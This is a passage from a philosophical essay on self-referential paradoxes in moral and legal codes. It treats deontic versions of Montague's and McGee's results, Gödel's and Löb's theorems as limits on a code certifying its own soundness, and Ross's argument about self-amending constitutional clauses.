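Bernard Williams denies that two duties combine into one, but this does not block the contradiction, because the derivation needs only the simpler idea that a single requirement extends to whatever follows from it.

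Critics have attacked that idea too, using Ross's objection about the letter and the Good Samaritan paradox. In the latter, suppose it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, whom thieves have robbed. "Jones helps Smith, whom thieves have robbed" implies that thieves have robbed Smith, so by closure it ought to be that thieves have robbed Smith. A common reply is that the duty is conditional. Jones ought to help given the robbery, but it is not the case that the robbery and the help together ought to happen.

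### Belief, and doing without closure

The self-endorsement proof has a close relative in the theory of belief. Richmond Thomason proved in 1980 that a believer who accepts arithmetic believes everything if she meets four conditions, which Perlis lists:

- If she believes A, she believes that she believes A.
- She believes that, if she believes A, then A is true.
- She believes every logical truth.
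- If she believes that A implies B, and she believes A, then she believes B.

The second condition is self-endorsement for belief. The believer considers a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". The second condition and her grasp of logic lead her to believe that she does not believe S, and therefore to believe S. By the first condition, she then believes that she believes S. Her beliefs now contradict each other, and since she accepts whatever follows from them, she believes everything.

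Thomason's second condition is easier to reject than its moral counterpart, O(O(A) → A). It has some appeal, since it would be odd to think "I believe it is raining, but it isn't." Yet someone who remembers her past mistakes can reasonably doubt whether believing a claim she has not yet examined would guarantee its truth. This doubt gives no reason to reject the moral condition, which does not imply that the code is right or that anyone follows it. A person who suspects that her code is mistaken can still see that it requires its own requirements to be met.

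Perlis blames such results partly on treating beliefs as fixed. An agent with exactly two beliefs can notice this and come to believe that she has exactly two, but then she has three and the new belief is false. This explanation seems right for people, who learn things one after another, but it is less useful for a moral code, which we usually take to imply all its consequences at once.

Thomason's theorem also assumes an ideal believer who accepts every consequence of her beliefs, which no human does. But Cross (2001), in *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief*, proved a similar result without assuming that belief is closed under deduction or ideal in any other way.

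A critic who gives up closure for "ought" should still expect similar trouble, because a related notion, "calls for", obeys closure by definition. A code calls for a claim if the claim follows, with the help of arithmetic, from things that ought to be the case. Ross's letter example may show that you can have a duty to post a letter without having a duty to post it or burn it. But the code still calls for "you post the letter or burn it", because that follows from "you post the letter".

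Suppose the critic still agrees that theorems ought to be the case, and also agrees that the code calls for its own requirements to be met. The second assumption is plausible because if people met all the requirements, whatever follows from them would also be true. If we now replace D with a claim equivalent to "the code does not call for this claim", the earlier steps still work and show that the code's requirements together imply a contradiction. No possible world meets all of them, so the code fails Marcus's test.

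### Restricting the rule about theorems

The rule that theorems ought to be the case seems the easiest to give up, since few philosophers defend it as a moral claim. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) remarks that predicate systems with the full rule "blow up extremely easily", and proves that a strong logic of knowledge becomes consistent with arithmetic if the rule is weakened. *A new modal liar* (Parent 2016) cites Dean's complaint that Montague's use of the rule was contentious.

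If only the truths of logic and arithmetic automatically ought to be the case, steps 1 to 4 still work, because D's equivalence to ¬O(D) is a theorem of arithmetic. But step 5 then fails, because "D ought to be the case" is not a truth of logic or arithmetic.

The weaker system is consistent. Suppose that what ought to be the case is exactly what follows from arithmetic together with every sentence of the form "O(A) → A". These premises cannot contradict one another, since all of them would be true if nothing ought to be the case. This "ought" therefore never conflicts with itself, and it obeys closure and self-endorsement.

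Steps 3 and 4 still hold, however, so D ought to be the case, and it ought to be that D is not obligatory. The code therefore contains a requirement that, by its own standards, it ought not to contain. This is not a contradiction, because things are often not as they ought to be. Usually that is because people behave badly, but this code would fail to meet its own requirements even if everyone behaved perfectly.

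### Dropping self-endorsement

The proof requires self-endorsement. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) reaches a parallel conclusion about knowledge. In its version of Montague's paradox, the contradiction depends on assuming that the knower knows its own truthfulness, and weakening that assumption restores consistency.

Dropping self-endorsement does not solve every problem. Vann McGee proved a theorem in 1985 about how closely a predicate can resemble truth. He assumed the three principles of standard deontic logic for a predicate, and added one about generalisations:

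If, for each number n, it ought to be that n has property F, then it ought to be that every number has property F.

McGee intended his theorem to be about truth. Fjellstad (2016), in *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, observed that its conditions amount to standard deontic logic, extended to cover "every" and "some", with "ought" as a predicate. The theorem therefore also applies to moral codes, and it does not assume self-endorsement.

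The proof uses levels of "ought". A sentence holds at the first level if it ought to be true, at the second if it ought to be that it ought to be true, and so on. For example, a tenant may be bound to pay a rent that nobody ought to be bound to pay. "The tenant pays" then holds at the first level but fails at the second. Let E be a sentence equivalent to "E fails at some level".

1. Suppose that every level holds for E. The second level holds, so it ought to be that the first level holds. The third level holds, so it ought to be that the second level holds. The same is true all the way up.
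2. By the principle about generalisations, it ought to be that every level holds for E.
3. If every level holds for E, then E is false. So it ought to be that E is false. But the first level is that E ought to be the case, and requirements do not conflict. The supposition in step 1 is therefore wrong, and some level fails for E.
4. "Some level fails for E" is equivalent to E, so we have proved E.
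5. Theorems ought to be the case, so the first level holds for E. That is now a theorem too, so the second level holds, and then the third, and so on.

The system proves that some level fails for E, but it also proves of each particular level that it holds. Logicians call this omega-inconsistency. It is like an auditor with an endless row of safes who certifies that at least one is empty and also certifies each one as full. Any finite number of her certificates are consistent with each other, but they cannot all be correct.

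Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, derived McGee's theorem from Löb's theorem, a result about what theories can prove about their own proofs. Some logicians answer the liar paradox by denying that whenever B follows from A and C follows from B, C follows from A. Cobreros and colleagues had claimed that McGee's argument depends on chaining inferences in this way and so would be blocked by rejecting the rule, but Fjellstad proved the result without chaining.

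### Is the system without self-endorsement consistent?

It is, and we can check this with an endless series of worlds. In World 0, nothing ought to be the case. In every later world, what ought to be the case is exactly what is the case in the world before it. The numbers are the ordinary ones in every world.

From World 1 onwards, the principles hold:

- Requirements do not conflict, because a claim and its denial are never both true in the preceding world.
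- Closure holds, because if A and "A implies B" are both true in the preceding world, then so is B.
- The principle about generalisations holds, because if each number has a property in the preceding world, then every number has it there.

If a claim is true in every world from World 10 onwards, then the statement that it ought to be the case is true in every world from World 11 onwards. Each use of the rule about theorems therefore moves the starting point one world later. A proof uses the rule only a finite number of times, so every theorem is true in all worlds from some point on. A contradiction is not true in any world, so the system cannot prove one.

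The worlds also help to explain omega-inconsistency. In World 5, E holds at the first five levels and fails at the sixth, which leads back past World 0, where nothing ought to be the case. In World 6, E fails at the seventh level. E holds at each level from some world onwards, but every world has a level where E fails, so no world makes all the theorems true.

Self-endorsement fails in the series, as it must. D is true in World 0, false in World 1, true in World 2 and so on, and O(O(D) → D) is false in every even-numbered world from World 2 onward. But if the worlds differ only in what ought to be the case, self-endorsement holds for all claims that do not use "ought". A code can therefore still include the requirement that people keep their promises and pay their debts as the code requires, without any risk from this argument. It has to drop self-endorsement only for some claims about what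 ought to be the case, and the natural candidates are the ungrounded ones.

Logicians disagree about how serious omega-inconsistency is. Fjellstad reports that Volker Halbach, Leon Horsten and Michael Sheard tolerate it in a well-known theory of truth because that theory proves no false claims of arithmetic. Hannes Leitgeb and Eduardo Barrio object that such a theory can no longer be about the ordinary numbers. Their objection seems stronger for a moral code, where the numbers count levels of obligation. The code makes a moral claim when it implies that E fails at some level, but it also implies that E holds at the first level, the second level and every other level anyone could reach.

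For a moral code, the principle about generalisations is the natural one to give up. Suppose an immortal woman owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day. For every number n, she ought not to open the bottle on day n, because the wine will be better the next day. It does not follow that she ought never to open it, since never opening it would waste the wine. The principle fails because there is no best day to open the bottle. The example is also a counterexample to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "Limit Assumption", the claim that there is always at least one best world.

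If we give up this principle, the omega-inconsistency disappears. Closure, consistency and the rule about theorems all hold in the ordinary numbers if we interpret what ought to be the case as exactly what the system proves. This is not a plausible account of morality, but it shows that the three principles are compatible with the ordinary numbers.

### Does it help to treat "ought" as an operator?

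So far "ought" has been a predicate that applies to names of sentences. Montague blamed the contradiction on the use of a predicate. Grim's *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* reports his conclusion that anyone who treats necessity as a predicate has to give up nearly the whole logic of necessity, including a system as weak as S1. Montague recommended an operator instead, like the O of standard deontic logic, and most logicians took his advice.

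The change removes the contradiction for "ought", because a formula cannot contain itself and so the language has no D. Self-endorsement is then consistent, and two worlds are enough to show this. One is our own, where people do wrong. The other is an acceptable world where they do not, and it is acceptable by its own standards.

A code that treats "ought" only as an operator can say less. Nicolai and Stern (2021), in *Modes of Truth*, discuss the sentence "Everything Mary believes is true", which is hard to formalise if "true" is a predicate and "believes" an operator, because "everything" has to range over the same objects in both halves. Moral codes contain many such sentences, for example "Some of the things the law requires are wrong". Cephalus's list has the same problem once it includes "Every rule on this list is correct". With operators alone, a code cannot state self-endorsement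 as a single principle about whatever ought to be the case, and has to state it separately for each claim.

One can add quantifiers that range directly over what sentences express, but Nicolai and Stern point out that paradoxes then return in another form. The philosopher Arthur Prior studied this form, which resembles the Cretan Epimenides's remark that all Cretans are liars.

Perlis, a computer scientist, argued that operators are no safer than predicates once a language can describe changes to its own sentences, as in "If you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have understood." He proved two theorems to this effect, one about an operator that asserts the result of replacing part of a sentence with something else. This operator leads to a contradiction without any principle about knowledge or necessity, so the result is more about substitution than about operators in general.

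His other theorem is more important for moral codes. It shows that combining a knowledge operator with a truth predicate leads to inconsistency, even when the predicate is restricted so as to be consistent by itself. The same method works for "ought". Let R be the sentence "It is not the case that it ought to be that R is true." The restricted predicate still makes "R is true" provably equivalent to R. By closure and the rule about theorems, we can then replace "R is true" with R after "it ought to be that", which makes R equivalent to ¬OR. The five steps of the earlier proof follow, with O as an operator throughout. A code is therefore again exposed to contradiction if it contains the operator "it ought to be that", self-endorsement and an ordinary word for truth.

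Grim reached a similar conclusion without a truth predicate. He extended arithmetic with variables that stand for sentences, and let certain sentences serve as codes for formulas, as numbers do in the usual diagonal lemma. He then proved a diagonal lemma for operators, and used it to derive Montague's paradox. He limited the paradox to operators that apply to the coded stand-in for a sentence. An operator that applies to the sentence directly can remain consistent, even if its principles look the same.

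One could object that Grim's operator is really a predicate. He partly accepts this, but replies that the line between predicates and operators is then less clear than Montague's followers assumed. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque had blurred that line in 1986 with a consistent treatment of knowledge as a predicate, which restricted its principles to sentences that correspond to formulas of the operator language. Grim concludes that what matters is how much a system lets us say with an expression, not the expression's grammatical form. Perlis was not satisfied with des Rivières and Levesque's restriction, because he thought that whatever justifies a principle for the operator should also justify it for the unrestricted predicate, unless there is a principled reason for the difference.

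Parent goes further and claims that the operator faces paradox even without coding. Let q be the proposition that q is not necessary. If necessity implies truth, then q is both true and false. Parent infers that the usual consistency proofs for such logics rest on inconsistent assumptions. This seems too strong. In those proofs a proposition is a set of worlds, and the argument can equally show that no set of worlds fits the definition of q, just as the argument about Rule 9 showed that no such bylaw could be in force. But a defender of operators who gives this reply has to explain what someone expresses by the grammatical sentence "What I am now saying is not something that ought to be the case."

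Treating "ought" as an operator therefore avoids the contradiction only as long as the code cannot describe its own claims. A list of duties about debts and honesty may never need to describe them, but a code that assesses its own rules must, and so it has to give up one of the principles below. The table assumes that "ought" is a predicate and that the other principles used in the relevant proof stay in place.

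| Principle | What it says morally | What giving it up costs |
|---|---|---|
| Closure: O(A → B) → (OA → OB) | What follows from requirements ought to be the case too | Requirements no longer extend to their consequences, and a similar proof applies to whatever the code "calls for" |
| Consistency: OA → ¬O¬A | The code never requires something and its opposite | Everything ought to be the case |
| Rule about theorems: from a proof of A, infer OA | Whatever the theory proves ought to be the case | If the rule covers only logic and arithmetic, the code contains a requirement that by its own standards it ought not to contain |
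| Self-endorsement: O(OA → A) | People ought to do what they ought to do | The code cannot demand this for every claim about "ought", though it can for ordinary conduct; omega-inconsistency remains |
| Generalisation: if each number ought to have F, it ought to be that all do | Endlessly many separate requirements add up to one | Little, given cases like the wine; omega-inconsistency disappears, but the contradiction from self-endorsement does not |

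## Whether a code can certify its own soundness: Gödel and Löb

The self-endorsement principle demands that people do what a code requires, but someone who doubts the code wants to know whether its requirements are right. A code is sound if every claim it establishes is correct, and it would be reassuring if a code could establish its own soundness. The rule added to Cephalus's list, "Every rule on this list is correct", was a crude attempt at this, and it did neither good nor harm. In a richer code the same rule produces contradictions, and two theorems by Gödel and one by the logician Martin Löb show why.

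Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern formal systems, so we have to treat a code as one, with a set of principles and some rules of inference. A code establishes a claim if the claim can be derived from its principles in a finite number of steps. For example, a code that contains "Everyone ought to pay their debts" and "Ana owes Ben ten pounds" establishes that Ana ought to pay Ben ten pounds. A critic can reject closure or self-endorsement on moral grounds when the question is what ought to be the case, but moral choice has no effect on what can be derived from given principles and rules. The facts about derivations lead to a limit on what codes can establish rather than to a paradox.

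### Gödel's two theorems

Suppose that a code meets three conditions:

- It is consistent, so it never establishes both a claim and its denial.
- A computer could check whether any given sentence is one of its principles, and whether any given derivation follows its rules.
- It contains enough arithmetic about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the last condition precisely. The seven simple axioms of Robinson arithmetic are enough for the first theorem, but the standard proofs of the second need somewhat more.

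By Gödel's first theorem, any such code is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a sentence the code neither establishes nor refutes. Applying the diagonal lemma to "the code does not establish" gives one such sentence, G, which is equivalent to "the code does not establish G".

Suppose the code established G. Then a derivation of G would exist, and because checking derivations is mechanical, the code could use its arithmetic to confirm that it exists. The code would then also establish the denial of G, making it inconsistent.

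Suppose instead that the code refuted G. It would then prove that some number encodes a derivation of G, although no number does and the code can confirm this for each number in turn. That would make the code omega-inconsistent. Gödel's 1931 proof therefore assumed slightly more than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a more complicated sentence.

If the code is consistent, it does not establish G, so G is true. We could add G as a new principle, but the enlarged code would have its own undecided sentence, and so would every later enlargement that a computer could still check.

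Gödel's second theorem is that such a code cannot establish its own consistency. The argument that a consistent code does not establish G is simple enough to carry out within the code, so the code establishes "If this code is consistent, then G". If it also established its own consistency, it would establish G, which no consistent code does.

Even a modest endorsement of itself can therefore make a code inconsistent. Suppose a code meets the conditions and we add the principle "This code, including this principle, is consistent". The diagonal lemma guarantees that we can write such a principle. The new code proves its own consistency in a single step, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent, even if the original was consistent.

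### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a code establishes a sentence equivalent to "the code establishes this sentence", a relative of the truth-teller. Löb answered the question in 1955. He also published a more general theorem, which he credited to an anonymous referee who was in fact Henkin.

By Löb's theorem, a code establishes "If this code establishes A, then A" only if it already establishes A. This is surprising because it seems that a sound code should be able to establish such a sentence for any A.

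Write P(A) for "the code establishes A". The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses three facts about P:

- (a) If the code establishes A, it also establishes P(A), because it can check the derivation.
- (b) The code establishes that if P(A → B) and P(A), then P(B), because joining the two derivations gives a derivation of B.
- (c) The code establishes that if P(A), then P(P(A)), because it can carry out the reasoning behind (a).

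Now suppose the code establishes P(A) → A. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence B equivalent to P(B) → A. The code establishes each of the following lines.

1. P(A) → A. This is the supposition.
2. B → (P(B) → A). This is half of the equivalence that defines B.
3. P(B) → P(P(B) → A). This follows from line 2 by (a) and (b).
4. P(B) → (P(P(B)) → P(A)). This follows from line 3 by (b).
5. P(B) → P(A). By (c), P(B) already gives the P(P(B)) that line 4 asks for.
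6. P(B) → A. This follows from lines 5 and 1.
7. B, because B is equivalent to line 6.
8. P(B). This follows from line 7 by (a).
9. A. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

Sentence B resembles the one in Curry's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its antecedent is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument relies on release for "true". "Establishes" has no release in general, so Löb's argument reaches A only when the code supplies release for A, as it does in line 1.

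If a code that meets the conditions establishes "If this code establishes that eating meat is wrong, then eating meat is wrong", it also establishes that eating meat is wrong, whatever its other principles are. The same holds for "Eating meat is not wrong". A code that establishes such a conditional for every claim therefore establishes every claim. Montague's theorem gives the same result if we read his K as "the code establishes", but Löb's theorem is more precise because it applies to one claim at a time. A consistent code can establish such conditionals only for verdicts it has already reached, and they add nothing to those verdicts.

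The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is an absurdity such as "0 = 1". If a code establishes that it does not establish "0 = 1", it also establishes "If this code establishes that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because an "if" statement with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, it then establishes that 0 = 1.

By the same reasoning, a consistent code that meets the conditions cannot establish, of any claim, that it does not establish that claim. A code that condemns torture cannot establish that it does not also permit torture. If a code has no verdict on whether a passer-by must pull a stranger out of a river, it cannot establish that it has none. Its readers may be able to work this out, but only by reasoning from outside the code.

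By contrast, the code does establish Henkin's sentence. Half of the sentence's definition is "If the code establishes this sentence, then this sentence", which is all that Löb's theorem needs. The wording of Rule 10, "Rule 10 is in force", does not determine whether the rule is in force, but a sentence that affirms its own derivability is derivable. This holds only if the code describes its derivations in the ordinary way, since Georg Kreisel had shown that under unusual descriptions such a sentence can fail to be derivable.

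Löb's theorem has a formal counterpart, □(□A → A) → □A, where □ means "it is provable that". According to the encyclopedia's *Provability Logic*, this formula first appeared in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic. If □ is replaced by O, for "it ought to be that", the formula makes everything obligatory for anyone who also accepts self-endorsement, O(OA → A) for every A. Someone who wants a usable self-endorsing code must therefore deny that "ought" obeys this formula as provability does.

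### Does Gödel show that ethics is incomplete?

Few moral codes meet the conditions of Gödel's theorems. People who claim that he proved ethics incomplete, or proved that no moral code can justify itself, assume that moral codes do.

Gödel's theorems apply to theories that can pick out the whole numbers and both add and multiply them, or do something equivalent. A moral code can weigh benefits without meeting this condition. A utilitarian adds up people's welfare and multiplies it by probabilities, but she may need only the real numbers, and Tarski proved that the standard theory of adding and multiplying real numbers is complete. A code that only counts and adds would also escape the theorems, because the theory of whole numbers under addition alone is complete. A code that describes its own derivations, however, does need the equivalent of whole-number arithmetic, so the theorems become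 relevant to it.

Gödel's theorem applies only to codes whose principles a computer could check, which excludes many more codes. "Act as a wise person would" comes with no procedure for deciding what follows from it. Nor does the theorem show that morality is incomplete if "morality" means the set of all moral truths, written down or not. The set of all truths of arithmetic is complete, and it escapes the theorem because no mechanical procedure can list it. At most, the theorem shows that no rulebook contains all the truths of both morality and arithmetic, which follows from the arithmetic alone.

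Even when a code meets all the conditions, the sentence it leaves undecided, G, is about numbers. One can turn it into a moral question artificially. Suppose Ben promises to pay Ana ten pounds if G is true, and otherwise owes her nothing. A code that requires people to keep promises then establishes that Ben ought to pay if and only if G is true, but leaves open whether he ought to pay. The code lacks a piece of mathematics, not a moral principle, and anyone who is sure that the code is consistent can conclude that G is true and that Ben ought to pay.

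In a moral dilemma, such as that of Sartre's student, a code gives two verdicts that cannot both be followed, whereas it gives no verdict on an undecidable sentence. One can settle an undecidable sentence by adding either it or its denial as a principle, and either addition is consistent. Adding principles does not remove the student's conflict, because everything that followed from the old principles still follows. He has to withdraw or qualify one of the duties.

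Ordinary gaps in a code, such as the failure of Cephalus's two rules to cover drowning strangers, are closer to undecidability, but they have no special connection with Gödel. As the encyclopedia's article on his theorems points out, we can make almost any complete theory incomplete by dropping an axiom. Gödel discovered that certain theories stay incomplete no matter how many axioms we add.

The claim that codes cannot justify themselves relies on Gödel's second theorem. Every consistent code that meets the theorem's conditions fails to prove its own consistency, so this failure is no sign of inconsistency. An inconsistent code can prove its own consistency, because in classical logic it proves everything. Someone who doubted a code would therefore learn nothing from a proof of its consistency that used only the code's own principles, so the proof that the theorem rules out would not have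 helped them.

Consistency is also a low standard for morality. "Everyone ought to be as cruel as possible" may well be consistent. People usually defend a moral code by appealing to particular cases, the consequences of following it or the reasons behind it, and the theorems do not restrict any of these.

A more ambitious argument is that moral insight surpasses any rulebook, because for every code we can see the truth of a sentence that the code cannot establish. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem refutes the view that minds are machines, because we can see that a machine's undecided sentence is true. The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that we can see this only if we can see that the machine is consistent. This reply is just as strong in ethics. People often fail to notice contradictions in their own codes, so it is hard to believe that they could certify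 the consistency of whatever code they were given.

### Law, the US Constitution and voting

Legal systems are a more promising case, since they have written rules and rules about making rules. Rogers and Molzon (1992), in *Some Lessons About the Law From Self-Referential Problems in Mathematics*, treated law as analogous to a formal system. Their counterpart to truth is what a court with jurisdiction would decide. They argued that lawyers already assume that the law is consistent, and that the law can describe itself. They concluded that no legal system can provide a derivable rule for every situation, so it is unfair to criticise a constitution for failing to determine every answer.

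The analogy is weakest at the condition about mechanical checking. Rogers and Molzon note that law is rich enough to include arithmetic, but no computer program decides what a court would decide. They also cite with approval legal scholar John Farago's argument that legal systems cannot be reduced to a finite recursive process and therefore cannot escape Gödel's theorem in that way. If this means that no mechanical procedure generates the law, then Gödel's theorem would not apply, which is the opposite of Farago's conclusion.

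Rogers and Molzon's main legal example does not behave like G either. Suppose that state A's rules direct a court to apply the law of state B, including B's rules about whose law to apply, and that B's rules direct it back to A. This is closer to a pair of truth-tellers than to the two-sentence liar paradox that Rogers and Molzon compare it to, because the court can choose either state's law without contradiction, and nothing in the two rules favours one choice. Hicks proposed that each state should refer only to the other's domestic rules, leaving out its rules about whose law to apply. This ordinary reform would fix the problem, but no reform of this kind could make arithmetic complete.

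They extend the argument to legal theories, writing that "theories generally cannot prove themselves", and they defend a regime of tolerance that cannot settle whether to tolerate intolerance. They are right that failing to prove itself does not discredit a theory. But Gödel's theorem guarantees only that some sentence is undecided, not that a particular gap is unavoidable. If it justified this gap, it would justify every gap in every statute. A legislature can decide how to treat intolerant groups.

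When Gödel applied for US citizenship, his witnesses were Albert Einstein and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *Gödel and the Constitution of the United States* reproduces an account of this by the logician Hao Wang. According to Wang, Gödel studied the Constitution carefully and told Morgenstern the day before the interview that he had found a legal and logical way to turn the country into a dictatorship. He started to explain this to the judge, who was not interested, and he left no record of the method.

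The Universe of Discourse's *The loophole in the U.S. Constitution* (2007) quotes Suber's explanation that the amending clause limits the procedure for amendments but not their content, so an amendment could abolish democratic institutions. If Suber is right, the flaw has nothing to do with incompleteness, because one could derive from the Constitution that it permits such an amendment. The flaw is not a contradiction either, though some philosophers think that a clause which amends itself is one.

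Gödel had other reasons to worry about constitutions. Guerra-Pujol (2025), in *Gödel's Loophole*, places the story in the context of the dictatorships of interwar Europe, including what Austrians called the self-elimination of their parliament. In 1933, when Gödel was working in Vienna, all three presiding officers of the Austrian parliament resigned in a dispute over a vote. The rules did not provide for this, and Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss used the gap to rule without parliament. One extra rule would have closed this gap, which was an ordinary omission and not a case of undecidability.

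A third attempt to carry Gödel's result over concerns collective decisions. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking must do at least one of four things:

- It sometimes fails to produce a ranking.
- It ranks one option above another although every voter prefers the second.
- It lets the group's ranking of two options depend on how voters rank a third.
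- It gives one voter the power of a dictator, whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

The difficulty arises even in simple majority voting. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability*, describe Arrow's and Gödel's theorems in a common framework. In their account, a voting method encodes each election as its outcome, much as a numbering scheme in arithmetic encodes each formula as a number. They show that both theorems amount to the non-existence of one type of expression, which they call "consistency-respecting". They count the majority cycle as self-referential because, if we follow it round, each option is preferred to itself.

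The mathematical link between Arrow's theorem and Gödel's is real, but it tells us little about codes that judge themselves. We can recover a formula from its Gödel number, but we can't recover individual votes from an election result, and none of the ballots in the cycle is about ballots or voting methods. Arrow's theorem directly limits a code that requires people to do whatever the community ranks highest, without relying on Gödel's theorem.

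### Vouching that the theorems allow

The theorems rule out one kind of certification, in which a code that can describe its own derivations guarantees everything it establishes. Several other kinds remain possible.

A stronger system can certify a weaker one. Adding the principle "Whatever the original code establishes is correct" to a sound code produces a larger code that establishes the original's consistency. Löb's theorem does not undermine this, because the new principle covers only claims established without it. Another code can certify the enlarged one, and so on, but no code in the series certifies itself. The assurance is also limited, because each code contains the one before it, so anyone who doubts the original has at least as much reason to doubt its successors. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent is more informative. It relies on a principle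 that extends mathematical induction beyond the whole numbers. Arithmetic cannot prove this principle, but some mathematicians find it acceptable on independent grounds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the difference between these kinds of vouching to explain his view of morality. Arithmetic plus the principle that whatever arithmetic proves is true is a respectable system, but arithmetic plus the principle that whatever this very system proves is true is inconsistent. He argued that, similarly, people should be able to trace each belief to a specific argument within a definite framework, and should never hold it merely because they believe it. He took "right" to refer to such a framework of values and arguments, rather than to whatever someone happens to prefer. He acknowledged that he relied on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, even when endorsing it, and that he could not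 show this to be inconsistent. He was right to be cautious, because Löb's theorem concerns a guarantee that covers everything a system proves, and a woman who thinks her moral judgement is usually reliable has not given herself such a guarantee.

Some systems of arithmetic are weak enough to prove their own consistency. The logician Dan Willard constructed such systems from the 1990s onwards. They can prove many facts about numbers, but they lack the principle that any two numbers have a product, which the usual argument for Gödel's second theorem needs. The details depend on which method of proof the system uses. Each system contains a principle stating that the whole system, including that principle, is consistent, and Willard proved from outside the system that adding it creates no contradiction. The assurance comes from his proof, since the principle itself provides no more support than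 the extra rule on Cephalus's list did.

Another approach is to change what "establish" means. Suppose a code counts a claim as established only if someone can derive it and no derivation of its denial comes earlier in some fixed ordering. Under this definition, which comes from Rosser, a code can prove that it never establishes "0 = 1". Similarly, a judge who always follows the earliest precedent she finds, and ignores any later one against it, will never have to follow two conflicting precedents, whether or not the precedents agree.

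The last option is to guarantee only some of a code's verdicts. Restricting the guarantee by subject does not help. Suppose an author adds "If this code establishes A, then A" only for claims about debts. By Löb's theorem, the code then establishes every claim about debts, including "Debts to thieves are binding" and its denial. If she adds the guarantee only for claims she would have accepted anyway, the effect is the same as adding those claims directly.

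A code can certify its own derivations up to a fixed length. For any claim A and any limit, say a million steps, either some derivation of A within the limit exists, in which case the code establishes A, or none exists, in which case the code can confirm this by checking every derivation up to that length. In both cases it establishes "If this code establishes A within a million steps, then A". The same holds for any other fixed number of steps, so the code can certify every derivation that anyone will ever write down. It cannot combine these guarantees into one that covers all lengths. The guarantees also would not reassure a doubter, because an inconsistent code would establish them too. She would have to check the derivations herself to learn anything.

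## The view that no norm may apply to itself

Nearly every paradox discussed so far depends on a norm or a claim that concerns itself. The simplest response is to forbid self-reference, so that a rule may govern conduct or other rules but never itself. Alf Ross defended this view in 1969, arguing that a sentence about itself has no meaning and that a constitution cannot authorise a change to its own rule for making changes.

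### Ross's argument from meaning

Ross held that if a meaningful sentence describes its subject, we can replace the description with a name and lose nothing. For example, we can say "Copenhagen has a harbour" instead of "The capital of Denmark has a harbour". But if we replace "this sentence" in "This sentence is false" with the sentence itself, we get "'This sentence is false' is false". The phrase "this sentence" is still there, and replacing it again only produces a longer sentence that contains it. Ross concluded that "one is never told what proposition" is supposed to be false. Hart called the regress an "asymptotic stutter".

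In *Self-Application*, Suber replies that the regress need not start, because once a sentence has a name, we don't have to take the name apart and look for descriptions inside it.

Ross accepted some sentences that mention themselves. *Four Alleged Paradoxes in Legal Reasoning* (Goldstein 1979) reports that he considered self-reference spurious when a sentence refers to itself only as a string of sounds or a grammatical construction. "This sentence has five words" is therefore acceptable.

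In 1964 Hart replied to an earlier version of Ross's argument, published in 1958. He thought that a law can meaningfully refer to itself if it also refers to other things, as such laws usually do. For example, a section of a statute might forbid anyone to amend any part of the statute, including that section. The statute's other provisions give the section a definite content, so its mention of itself has something definite to refer to. Ross answered that such a section has meaning only where it concerns other things. That is hard to believe of the paperback's condition of sale, which contains the words "including this condition". Ross would have to treat those words as meaningless, although any buyer can tell what they require.

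Ross's test rejects some harmless sentences, and it also admits Quine's liar sentence, a paradox it was meant to exclude. The subject of that sentence is a phrase in quotation marks, and a quotation is already a name, so nothing is left to replace.

### Can an amending clause authorise its own replacement?

Ross's second argument is about section 88 of Denmark's 1953 constitution, which sets out how the constitution can be amended. Parliament must pass an amendment and, after a general election, pass it again unchanged. Voters must then approve it in a referendum, by a majority of the votes cast and by at least 40 per cent of the electorate. Suppose the Danes want to raise this figure to 50 per cent. Can they use section 88 to change section 88?

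"Two, and only two, answers seem possible," Ross wrote, in a passage that Futility Closet (2016) quotes, and he found both unacceptable. If the answer is no, there is no legal way to change section 88. If it is yes, we have to accept an inference that Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. People may amend the constitution by procedure 1, and only by procedure 1. (This is section 88.)
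2. By procedure 1, they have adopted a new clause: "People may amend the constitution by procedure 2, and only by procedure 2."
3. Therefore, people may amend the constitution by procedure 2, and only by procedure 2.

If 45 per cent of the electorate later vote for another amendment, and they are a majority of those voting, the amendment succeeds under line 1 and fails under line 3. The conclusion denies the first premise, so the argument cannot be sound. Ross's principle was that one norm's being in force never implies that a conflicting norm is in force.

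This argument does not depend on the wording of section 88. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) points out that nothing in the section's text establishes that it refers to itself. Joseph Raz, replying to Ross in 1972, tried to show that section 88 and any other basic norm can be reworded to avoid self-reference. For example, a clause might read, "If parliament and the voters approve a text in the following way, that text becomes part of the constitution." The clause does not mention itself, but it applies to itself when someone uses it to adopt a text that replaces it. A ban on self-reference therefore does not prevent a norm from applying to itself.

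### Old rules and new rules

Lines 1 and 2 directly establish that the new clause is in force, which contradicts nothing. Line 3 also requires release, the step from a rule in force to its content, and a rule's content holds only while the rule is in force. If a bylaw closed the park at dusk in 1990 and the council has since repealed it, the bylaw does not show that the park closes at dusk today. On this reading, line 1 describes the law before the amendment and line 3 describes the law after it, so they do not conflict.

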